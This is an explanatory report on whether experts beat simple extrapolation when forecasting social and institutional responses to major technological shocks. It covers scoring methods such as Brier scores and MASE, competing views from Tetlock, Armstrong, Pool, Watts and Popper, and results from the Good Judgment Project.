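# How well experts can predict society's response to a major technological shock

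## What is being predicted and how forecasts are scored

A technological shock is a new technology, or a sudden advance in one, large enough to break existing social or economic trends. Electrification and the internet were both examples. When a shock arrives, governments, firms and the public ask experts how people will react to the technology and what courts, employers, professions and political parties will do about it. Since the 1980s, a fairly small group of psychologists and social scientists has been checking such answers by collecting dated predictions and comparing them with what happened.

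The most important comparison is between experts' forecasts and simple extrapolation, which anyone can do without special knowledge by assuming that things will stay as they are or keep changing as they have been. Whether experts do better depends a good deal on what they are predicting, who counts as an expert, and how their forecasts are scored.

### Four kinds of prediction

Predictions about a new technology tend to mix four things: what it can do, how fast people and firms adopt it, what people think and do about it, and how institutions respond. An engineer who predicts that robo-taxis will be able to drive anywhere a human can by 2030 is forecasting a capability. The share of city trips they carry in 2030 is a measure of adoption. Public reaction includes whether passengers trust them, whether taxi drivers block the streets in protest, and whether voters rank the issue among their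 top concerns. Institutional response includes whether a city council licenses or bans the cars, whether insurers cover them, and who a court decides must pay after a crash.

Society's response to a major technological shock includes the social response, meaning adoption and public reaction, and the institutional response of councils, insurers and courts. An engineer can predict a technology's capability correctly and still be wrong about all of these, so capability forecasts matter here only as a comparison.

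*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes invention (a new method, such as the large language model), innovation (a product, such as an AI code editor) and diffusion, in which individuals first try the product and people later adapt their habits to it. Progress can stall at any of these steps, and the ones between a working method and a changed society are easy to underrate.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) argues that economic forecasts about AI are unavoidably joint forecasts about capability and diffusion. Its survey therefore gave respondents three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what would happen to the economy in each. It told them that the scenarios described capabilities only, and that regulation, social norms or integration trouble could delay real use. Their answers are conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen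 if a stated event occurs. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run concerned the effects of highly capable AI rather than the pace of AI progress. This result covers growth and employment and may not carry over to opinion or law, but it suggests that even a perfect capability forecast would leave much of the disagreement unresolved. Nobody can score a conditional forecast, however, if its scenario never comes about.

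The survey also covered which policies respondents would support. These answers are different from forecasts of how institutions will respond, though the two are easy to confuse. An economist can know which retraining scheme would work best without knowing whether Congress will fund it.

Other researchers forecast adoption directly, with a number and a date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts of AI capabilities, adoption and impact from 339 experts. The median expert expects AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030. Checking that forecast requires measuring how much people use AI at work, which tests of a model's capabilities don't do.

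### Who counts as an expert

A domain expert is someone with professional or scholarly knowledge of the subject of the forecast. Researchers identify experts using rules that are cruder than they would like. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) would have preferred a test similar to doctors' board exams, but none existed, so they counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) judged expertise by whether team members had published on the topic. Karger and colleagues recruited economists based on their publications, conference talks and university posts, and added employees of leading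 AI companies and policy researchers at think tanks.

None of these rules is designed to find people who know how a public or a legislature reacts to something new. An employee of an AI company is a domain expert on what its models can do, but may be a layperson on whether parents will let their children confide in those models. It isn't obvious which profession, if any, has the relevant knowledge.

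Superforecasters are a separate group, identified by their record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, whatever their field. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Each year the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). Their record was in short-term geopolitical forecasting, so their skill at forecasting reactions to a technology needs to be tested.

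### Tournaments and retrospective studies

In a forecasting tournament, people answer the same questions about what will happen by a set date, and the organisers score their answers against what happened. The best known ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, set hundreds of questions for five competing teams, and the Good Judgment Project won.

Organisers require a number and a date so that forecasters can't explain away their mistakes. "Might happen" can mean a chance of 10% or of 90%, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out, and a forecaster who seems to be wrong can always reply that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. Organisers also try to write questions that pass the "clairvoyance test", which means a clairvoyant could answer them without asking what any of the words meant.

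Making forecasts scorable usually means asking narrow questions with short horizons. One sample question in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea in 2013 would kill at least one person. The organisers picked questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which excluded events that were nearly certain or very unlikely. Most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, according to Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). A good record on such questions is weak evidence that the same people could predict what a society will look like ten years after a technology arrives.

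Longer exercises are rare because researchers have to wait years for the outcomes. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters about events up to 25 years away, including which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and the last forecasts came due in 2022. The questions were a sideline because few people expected forecasters to show any skill that far ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that, as a result, the samples were small, the measures of expertise were poor, the probability scale was flawed, and the forecasters were rushed.

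Retrospective studies avoid the wait for outcomes by grading old predictions against events that have already happened. This is often the only way to see a decade or more of a technology's consequences. Muehlhauser, working for the grantmaker then named Open Philanthropy, searched for such studies of forecasts spanning ten years or more and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

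Vague wording is the most obvious problem in scoring forecasts. Forecasters in 1964 expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. "Wide access" could mean thousands, millions or billions of people, and the forecast came true in quite different decades depending on the reading. The grader has to choose a reading while already knowing what happened, and a grader who grew up with the internet will easily see it in that description. Precise wording doesn't always help. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but the two sources researchers found for checking it had no figures for that year.

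Past forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. The predictions that people remember are also unrepresentative, because people reprint brilliant successes and ridiculous failures and forget the dull forecasts in ministry reports. Muehlhauser observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on lists of anecdotes, with optimists citing successes and pessimists citing failures.

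Tournaments grade forecasts reliably, but mostly over periods too short to show how society responds to a major technological shock. Retrospective studies cover long enough periods, but their grading is unreliable. They also usually don't work out what a simple rule would have predicted at the time, so readers can't tell how hard the original predictions were.

### Baselines

A simple rule of this sort is a baseline. Two of them do most of the work. The no-change forecast predicts that the latest known value will persist. If $y_T$ is the latest value and $h$ is the number of steps ahead, then

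$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T$$

Trend extrapolation extends the recent direction and rate of change. In its simplest version, the forecaster draws a straight line from the first observation to the last and carries on:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T + h\,\frac{y_T - y_1}{T-1}$$

No-change forecasts and straight trend lines take about a minute to work out by hand, but both are harder to beat than they look. The textbook section *Some simple forecasting methods* describes such rules as "surprisingly effective" and uses them as benchmarks. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter on business forecasting, reports the forecasting researcher Morlidge's finding that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts were no better than a no-change forecast. Straight trend lines tend to overshoot at long horizons, as *Trend methods* explains, so many forecasters flatten the line further out.

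Simple extrapolation seems to be the right benchmark for experts because a government or firm could do it without hiring one, using only public data and at almost no cost. Any accuracy beyond it is what the expertise adds. Raw accuracy is a poor measure because anyone can be accurate by sticking to easy predictions. In his early work, Tetlock compared experts with random guessing, which he called the dart-throwing chimp. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that this was unfair to experts, since the questions were hard and the short list of permitted answers kept the random guesses from being absurd. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, accepts this objection but thinks experts should have been compared with simple extrapolation instead.

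A technological shock by definition breaks trends, so extrapolation should do badly after one, and experts should have their best chance of beating it. But an expert who beats the no-change forecast after a shock may only have guessed that something would change, and in which direction. A truly new technology, as robo-taxis once were, may also have no past data to extrapolate. Researchers then have to use another baseline, perhaps the adoption of earlier technologies or the aggregate forecast (the median or average) of ordinary members of the public. Choosing one takes judgement, and they should do it before the outcomes are known.

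### Scoring probabilities

Some questions about society's response have a yes-or-no answer, and there the forecaster gives a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over $N$ questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose an expert gives a 70% chance that a parliament will pass a law on a new technology by the end of next year. The score is $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the law passes by then and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

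The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the measure for weather forecasts. His original version, in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". Scores on yes-or-no questions are therefore twice as large as those from the formula above and run from 0 to 2. The IARPA tournament used Brier's original version, so its scores need halving before comparison.

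Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game, and a line of algebra shows that he got one. If the true chance of the event is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster controls only $(f-p)^2$, which is zero when $f = p$. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they actually believe, and false certainty worsens their score on average. The remaining term, $p(1-p)$, is due to chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.02 for an event with a 2% chance. A low Brier score may therefore mean only that the questions were easy, so a baseline is again necessary.

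The natural baseline for probabilities is the base rate, the frequency with which such events happen. In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, and someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

The constant 30% forecast is still perfectly calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur, and it rained on 30% of the occasions. But the forecast didn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster has to be calibrated and also give probabilities closer to 0% or 100% when the evidence allows. Forecasters often go too far towards these extremes. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain was more frequent after higher probabilities, but it rained only about half the time after forecasts of 80% or more.

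### Scoring quantities

Much of the social response to a technology is a matter of quantity: the percentage of adults who use it, say, or who distrust it. For such series Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It is a forecast's average error divided by the average one-step change in the past data. With $T$ past values and $H$ forecasts:

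$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h}\right|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-1}\right|}$$

Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is a ratio of two errors, so it has no units. Researchers can therefore use it to compare an error in percentage points of party support with an error on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction. The Forecasting Collaborative chose MASE for this reason for its tournaments on social change during the COVID-19 pandemic.

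In an invented example, 40, 42, 41 and 43 percent of adults use a new technology in four successive years. An expert forecasts 44 and 45 percent for the next two years, and the outcomes are 46 and 50. The past yearly changes were 2, 1 and 2 percentage points, an average of 1.67. The expert missed by 2 and then 5 points, an average of 3.5, which is 2.1 times the average past change.

| Forecaster (invented data) | Forecasts | Errors | Average error | MASE |
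|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 44, 45 | 2, 5 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| No-change forecast | 43, 43 | 3, 7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Trend extrapolation | 44, 45 | 2, 5 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

A MASE of 1 equals the typical error of a no-change forecast made one step ahead in the past data. The expert's MASE was 2.1 and the no-change forecast's was 3.0 over the same two years, so the expert's errors were 30% smaller. Both scores were above 1 because the two new years were less calm than the past and the second forecast reached two steps ahead. A MASE of 2.1 therefore doesn't mean that the expert did twice as badly as assuming no change; that comparison requires both forecasts' scores over the same period. The Forecasting Collaborative gives the same warning about its own results, because it divided errors from the first year of the pandemic by changes from the years before.

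The last row of the table, however, shows that the expert's knowledge added nothing over trend extrapolation. The series had been rising by one point a year, from 40 to 43, so extrapolation also gives 44 and 45.

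## Four views of what experts can foresee

Researchers disagree about how often experts improve on simple extrapolation, and about what goes wrong when they don't. Most lean towards one of four views. The extrapolation view is that experts forecast social change no better than a simple rule does. The skill view is that some people are accurate forecasters, and that good methods can find them, train them and pool their judgements. The domain-knowledge view is that experts do well when the question fits what they know. The limits view is that collective reactions depend so heavily on chance and imitation that nobody can forecast them well.

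### The extrapolation view

In *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (1980), the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong argued that a little knowledge of a subject improves forecasts of change, but that more adds almost no accuracy. People can acquire that little quickly, so he advised businesses, "Don't hire the best expert, hire the cheapest expert." The advice was broader than his claim, because he thought experts were useful for judging current conditions.

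Armstrong's explanation is partly that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe. He cites a puzzle in which the psychologist P. C. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects "add two each time" will typically try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and become more confident. Trying 1, 2, 10, which also fits the rule, would expose the mistake. He thinks expertise makes this bias worse, because the more expert people feel, the less they use contrary evidence.

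People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Armstrong describes flight instructors who noticed that trainees often did worse after praise and concluded that praise was harmful. But a more ordinary flight usually follows an exceptionally good one, whatever the instructor does. An adviser on public opinion could easily make the same mistake. If a government launches a campaign when alarm about a new technology is at its peak, alarm will probably fall afterwards, and the adviser may credit the campaign.

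Clients don't necessarily correct these errors. Armstrong suggests that many want protection from blame more than accuracy, and hiring a famous expert protects them even when the forecast fails. That would favour advisers who sound sure of themselves.

Igor Grossmann, the psychologist who founded the Forecasting Collaborative, warns in a University of Waterloo *Q&A* (2023) that researchers may know how to explain a phenomenon without knowing what it will do next. He recalls a colleague telling a major conference that their theory "predicted everything in the pandemic". Grossmann also asks whether laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory. For example, an experiment might show that isolation lowers people's mood, but not how a whole country's mood changes in a lockdown, when incomes, news and family life all change at once.

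The psychologists Hutcherson and Varnum, in *The limits of expert judgment*, call it "bad advice" to tell a policymaker at the start of the pandemic to ask social scientists how people will react, though many would give it. They report that experts' forecasts were generally no more accurate than the public's and often worse than those of simple statistical models.

Armstrong mostly compared experts with people who knew less. Even if the two groups were equally accurate, both might do better or worse than a no-change forecast. His evidence therefore supports hiring cheaper forecasters more directly than it supports replacing forecasters with a trend line.

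### The skill view

Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers accept much of this criticism of the average expert. Tetlock himself popularised the comparison with a dart-throwing chimp. But they think some people forecast much more accurately than others, and that these differences are partly stable over time.

Tetlock's early explanation was that experts' accuracy depends on how they think. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he contrasted hedgehogs, who apply one big idea everywhere, with foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. He thought foxes made better forecasters. Hedgehogs tell simpler and more confident stories, which helps explain why the best-known experts may not be the most accurate.

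On this view, people can also become more accurate with practice. Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a law on robo-taxis by the end of next year. A careful forecaster starts with the share of comparable bills that have passed in a similar period, then adjusts for the government's majority and the strength of the taxi lobby. The forecaster usually makes small revisions as news arrives, and scores the forecasts at the end. Someone who starts with a theory of how politicians treat technology companies may never look up how often bills pass.

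Tetlock and Mellers add methods for groups. Organisers can identify accurate forecasters from their scores, teach them about probability, let them argue in teams, and average their answers, giving more weight to those with the best records. Averaging helps because individual errors partly cancel out, but it can also leave the group too cautious. If several people each have a different piece of evidence that a law will pass, the combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them has alone. The Good Judgment Project therefore sometimes moved its averages closer to 0% or 100%.

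Their answer to Armstrong is that experts fail to learn because hardly anyone checks predictions against outcomes. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a sociologist who predicts that a technology will weaken family ties may wait twenty years for an answer, and then get an ambiguous one. Forecasting tournaments provide the missing feedback, at least on short-range questions.

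The skill view depends on accurate forecasters staying accurate. If accuracy were luck, forecasters in the top 2% one year would on average fall back to the middle the next. The view also depends on skill at forecasting geopolitics carrying over to forecasting how society reacts to a new technology.

### The domain-knowledge view

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, spent much of his career studying the social effects of communications technology. *What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997) quotes his view that people who relied on traditional political ideas "cannot begin to imagine the changes that lie ahead". Pool started with what a technology made cheap or easy, then worked out which habits and institutions had depended on that thing being expensive or hard. He expected new communications to put pressure on nation states, large bureaucracies and very large cities. Forecasts of this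 kind identify a mechanism and a direction of change, but not how large the change will be or when it will happen.

Sometimes he was more specific. In 1968 he predicted that by 2018 it would "be cheaper to store information in a computer bank than on paper", and discussed what this would mean for records such as tax returns and census forms. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) reports that the historian Jill Lepore counted him among the more prescient forecasters of 1968.

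Pool claimed little certainty. He joked that if three outcomes had probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, he would predict the last one and also predict that he would be wrong, since there was a 60% chance of one of the others. An expert can know which outcome is most likely and still be wrong more often than right, which is one reason to ask experts for probabilities rather than a single best guess.

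He also wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction," a line quoted in American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*. If scholars still can't agree on how the telephone changed society, they will struggle to grade any forecast of its effects.

Many behavioural scientists who advised on the COVID-19 pandemic reasoned in a similar way. In spring 2020 the psychologist Jay Van Bavel and dozens of colleagues reviewed research on threat, social norms, trust and leadership for governments trying to change people's behaviour. They wrote that frightening messages work best when people believe they can do something about the danger, and may otherwise make them defensive. A health ministry can use this finding when drafting a leaflet, even though it doesn't predict how many people will stay at home in May.

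The strongest argument for domain knowledge is that many decisions need only a mechanism and a direction. A city council that knows taxi drivers will oppose robo-taxis because they fear for the value of their licences can prepare an offer without knowing when the first strike will happen. However, directions are easier to get right than amounts, since a coin toss gets half of all two-way questions right.

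Pool's record shows how hard it is to judge an expert from a few well-known predictions. Etheredge credits him with being one of the few social scientists to forecast the breakup of the Soviet Union. But Etheredge also says that Pool belonged to a generation who thought social science was steadily replacing ideology in public policy, and who were completely surprised when politicians such as Ronald Reagan revived it. Pool was knowledgeable about both subjects, so nobody could have told in advance which forecast to trust from his expertise alone.

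### The limits view

The sociologist Duncan Watts thinks that much of what makes prediction hard lies in social systems. People watch and copy one another, so small early accidents can grow into large differences. In a passage from his book *Everything Is Obvious*, quoted in Farnam Street's *Duncan Watts*, he writes that the complexity of the social world "severely restricts the kinds of predictions we can make". People underrate this limit because they can always explain an outcome afterwards. Farnam Street also quotes his conclusion that, by explaining every surprise, "we deceive ourselves into believing that we can make predictions that are impossible."

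Watts also helped to state the claim in a form that researchers can test. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, separate errors due to poor models or missing data from errors that would remain even with a perfect model. Let $S$ be how successful something becomes, and let $Q$ be its "skill", meaning every stable quality of the thing itself that affects its success. The share of variation due to luck is

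$$F = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid Q)]}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} = 1 - R^2$$

where $R^2$ is the share that an ideal model would explain. If $F$ is near 0, success is as predictable as the return of a comet. If it is near 1, success is more like the roll of a die, and even a perfect forecaster can only state the odds. $F$ resembles the $p(1-p)$ term in the expected Brier score, which no forecaster can reduce.

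Nobody observes $Q$ directly, so we can't tell from a poor forecast how much of the error was luck. Watts and his co-authors therefore studied the spread of posts on Twitter, where the data are unusually rich, and their best model still explained less than half of the variation. They expect most other social systems to be harder to predict, partly because the data are worse.

The economist Timur Kuran adds that people hide what they think. After the eastern European revolutions of 1989, he argued that citizens had concealed their opposition for so long that even dissidents couldn't tell how close the regimes were to falling. If employees similarly hide their objections to a technology their managers like, a survey may show acceptance until shortly before a revolt.

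### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could show by logic alone that nobody can predict the course of history. He was arguing against "historicism", his word for the belief, which he found in Marx, that history follows laws towards a fixed end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out his argument as follows. Knowledge affects what happens in society, and it changes over time. People can't know now what they will discover later, because if they did, they would already have discovered it. So they can't predict the future of society.

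The early telephone shows how a later discovery can make a well-informed forecast wrong. In 1893 an entrepreneur in Hungary began a telephone newspaper, which sent news, concerts and lectures down the line and eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers, according to American Heritage. A forecaster that year who understood telephones and their users perfectly could reasonably have expected people to use them to listen to broadcasts, but radio later did that job better.

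Popper also argued that scientists mostly make conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes him, but modern society has none of these properties. A trend is not a law, since it may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. This objection applies to extrapolation at least as much as to expertise, especially after a technological shock.

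The usual reply to the argument about knowledge is that people can foresee the outline of a discovery without the details. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build it. This reply works better for machines than for society's response to them. Someone could know that pictures will travel through the air without knowing whether families will watch at home or crowds will watch in halls. That may depend on the missing details, such as the price of a set.

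A Mises Wire article raises a different objection. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge people don't have now, so his claim that they lack it is true by definition. This can't prove that any such knowledge will appear, or that nobody can correctly guess what later generations will believe. The author still thinks unforeseen discoveries will probably shape history, as they have before. On this view, experience makes Popper's conclusion probable, which is still a problem for forecasters.

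Popper limits his own argument in a preface quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* He says that it allows predictions of what will happen under certain conditions, and that it rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1959) doubted that anyone held the view Popper was attacking, asking "who has actually maintained what he is so efficiently destroying?" Few people who advise a city on robo-taxis believe in laws of history. Popper's argument matters to them mainly when the technology is still changing quickly and the forecast extends many years ahead.

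### Where the views are compatible

These views conflict less than they seem to, because their holders are often answering different questions. Armstrong told clients to look for disconfirming evidence, compare several hypotheses and consult at least three independent experts, preferably six to ten. Tetlock and Mellers would agree with all of this advice. Hutcherson and Varnum, despite their doubts about experts, found that teams forecast better when they had expertise in the subject, which supports Pool. Pool reasons from a change in costs to a change in behaviour, which is close to the conditional prediction that Popper allowed.

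The limits view also helps explain why extrapolation works. Martin and colleagues distinguish forecasts made before a process starts from "peeking", which means forecasting from its early results. Peeking generally works much better, because things already popular tend to become more so. Trend extrapolation is a simple kind of peeking, and it can do well without understanding why people like a product.

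All four views could be right about robo-taxis. A trend line may be the best guide to the number of trips next year in a city where the cars have run for several years. A pool of skilled forecasters may be best at predicting whether the council will license a second company by December. A specialist in transport labour may know which drivers will object and what would satisfy them. Perhaps nobody can predict whether a video of one crash will lead to a national ban.

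### Where they part

People who hold the extrapolation view expect experts to do no better than simple rules under ordinary conditions. Tetlock and Mellers expect the same of many individual experts, but think selected and pooled forecasters will beat those rules. Tournaments can test this disagreement fairly directly, since both sides accept the same scores.

The views differ more when a trend breaks and extrapolation fails. Pool's approach is most valuable if understanding the mechanism gives a forecaster an advantage in such cases. But Armstrong's claim was specifically about forecasting change, so he would expect the leading specialist to do no better than a cheaper one even here. On the limits view, everyone does worse, because the early accidents that will decide the outcome haven't happened yet.

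It is also unclear how well people who correctly predict machines can predict their effects on society. In 1968 J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly predicted that networks would carry pictures and text and let people operate computers from a distance. But he added, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess." Lepore found that most of the machines in that year's forecasts had consequences "wildly different" from the expected ones. The economist Nathan Rosenberg said much the same about the telephone, the laser and the computer in Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*. Pool thought a specialist in a technology's social effects could do better.

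Whether forecast accuracy has a fixed limit is harder to settle, because weak methods and an unpredictable world both produce bad forecasts. More data and better models should keep reducing the errors if methods are the problem. If accuracy levels off while the data keep improving, chance becomes the more likely explanation, though someone could still find a better model.

Even if there is a limit, better methods could help if forecasters are still well short of it. They could also help people state the odds honestly when they can't predict the outcome. A government that expects large gains from better forecasting should pay for tournaments and training. One that expects small gains has more reason to follow Popper's advice to pursue one specific policy goal at a time, watch for unintended effects and correct them.

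## Do experts beat simple extrapolation on political and global questions?

On most of the political and global questions that researchers have scored, the average expert did about as well as simple extrapolation or slightly worse. Specialists clearly beat extrapolation on at least one topic, the spread of nuclear weapons. The evidence comes mainly from four projects, and the best known, the Good Judgment Project, did not compare its forecasters with a trend line in its main published results.

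### Tetlock's study of expert political judgment

Between 1984 and 2003, Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to PanAm Post's *Why experts almost always get it wrong* (2019), the experts included government officials, professors and journalists, many of whom regularly commented or advised on political and economic trends.

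Most questions had three possible outcomes: little change, change in one direction, or change in the other. For example, an expert might divide 100% among a governing party losing seats, keeping about the same number, or gaining some. This format makes baselines easy to apply. Random guessing gives each outcome a third, a no-change forecast gives 100% to little change, and a base-rate rule uses how often each outcome has happened before.

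The experts did slightly better than random guessing. An essay in Cato Unbound says the average expert did slightly worse than simple extrapolation, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* says that forecasters "usually lost" to it. But Tetlock compared forecasters with several rules, and the average forecaster beat or tied some of them, according to a summary of his book by the investment research firm CXO Advisory. The gap between experts and the simplest rules was therefore probably small.

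More elaborate statistical models did much better than the best human forecasters. The forecasters could predict no more than about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the best type of model explained 47% on average, according to a passage quoted in *Book review expert political judgment* (2019). These models predict a variable from its own past values and those of related variables, so they take more work than a trend line. Their success shows that chance doesn't fully explain the experts' poor record. If everything the best forecasters left unexplained had been due to chance, no model could have reached 47%.

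Experts forecasting on their own subjects also did little better than "dilettantes", a term many readers have misunderstood. The research consultancy Arb checked the book for its review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), and found that the dilettantes were people with PhDs forecasting outside their specialism. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. Both results fit Armstrong's claim that expertise adds little beyond basic knowledge.

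Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later wrote that experts had trouble beating base rates on leader turnover, policy changes and economic indicators. Of these, policy changes are the closest to an institutional response to a technology. Tetlock and his colleagues also complain that critics exaggerated the failure, since the study did not show that experts were as bad as random guessing. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock says that using the book to dismiss experts' warnings about Brexit was "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

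Thinking style distinguished good forecasters from bad ones, but years of experience didn't. Collins reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts within their own field, where they presumably had the most material for defending a favourite theory. Cato Unbound describes one group of experts that clearly lost to random guessing and another that sometimes beat extrapolation by a small margin. The distinction is therefore more useful for deciding which experts to distrust than for finding one who can beat extrapolation.

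Accuracy also fell as forecasts reached further into the future. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that hardly anyone forecasting five years ahead did noticeably better than chance, and those who did were no better than simple extrapolation.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project tested whether better methods could improve on this record. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments from the project's first two years. The first year began with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Over the two years, participants forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

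The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and extend past trends when forecasting quantities, so part of the skill it taught was using simple baselines. Chang, Chen and colleagues found in *Developing expert political judgment* that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of the four years.

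The scores below come from the second year. They are half the published figures, so that always forecasting 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.25.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
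| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Working in teams improved forecasts more than training did, apparently because members shared news and explained their reasoning. Selecting the best forecasters made the largest difference. The researchers put the first year's 60 best performers in five elite teams. In the middle two weeks of a question, their error scores were about half those of untrained people working alone.

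Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the first year's winners slipped back towards the average in the second year, which is good evidence that some people really are better at short-range political forecasting. It is harder to say how much of their advantage was talent, because all 60 winners joined elite teams, leaving no equally good forecasters in ordinary conditions for comparison. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in regular teams.

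Frequent revision helps when news arrives every week and the question closes in three months, but much less when a government needs a single forecast now of how people will use a technology in ten years. Revision can't explain all of the superforecasters' lead, because the lead was already large in the first week of a question. Tetlock told the Edge class that they were about as accurate 400 days ahead as regular forecasters were 80 days ahead. That is an impressive gain, but 400 days is still far short of ten years.

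Even the best methods failed on some questions. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. Good forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for such a period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, slightly worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 0.66.

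Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report that the project, with all its methods combined, beat the simple average of the crowd. That is a demanding comparison, but it doesn't show whether the forecasters beat extrapolation. In the first week, untrained people working alone scored only a little better than a constant 50% forecast, so a base-rate rule might have been hard to beat.

### Were superforecasters compared fairly with experts?

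In 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that superforecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret intercepts, and the claim spread widely.

The main published comparison covers 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of the company Good Judgment, say that the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than a prediction market inside the intelligence community. In a prediction market, people trade contracts on an event, and the price serves as its probability. But the project's method combined forecasts from superforecasters and many regular participants. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that nobody has data showing whether individual superforecasters were more accurate than individual analysts.

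The two sides also combined their forecasts differently, since the project used a weighted and adjusted average while the analysts used a market with few traders. When Arb compared the project's own prediction market with the analysts' market, they performed about equally. Much of the project's 34.7% advantage may therefore come from its better method of combining forecasts. Good Judgment replies that a market made up only of superforecasters did as well as the adjusted average the following year, but no analysts took part in that comparison.

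It isn't clear that the analysts were acting as domain experts. Christian Ruhl, replying to Arb, pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. On the other hand, *Too soon to tell* (2019) notes that the analysts in the market had chosen to take part, and may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either is.

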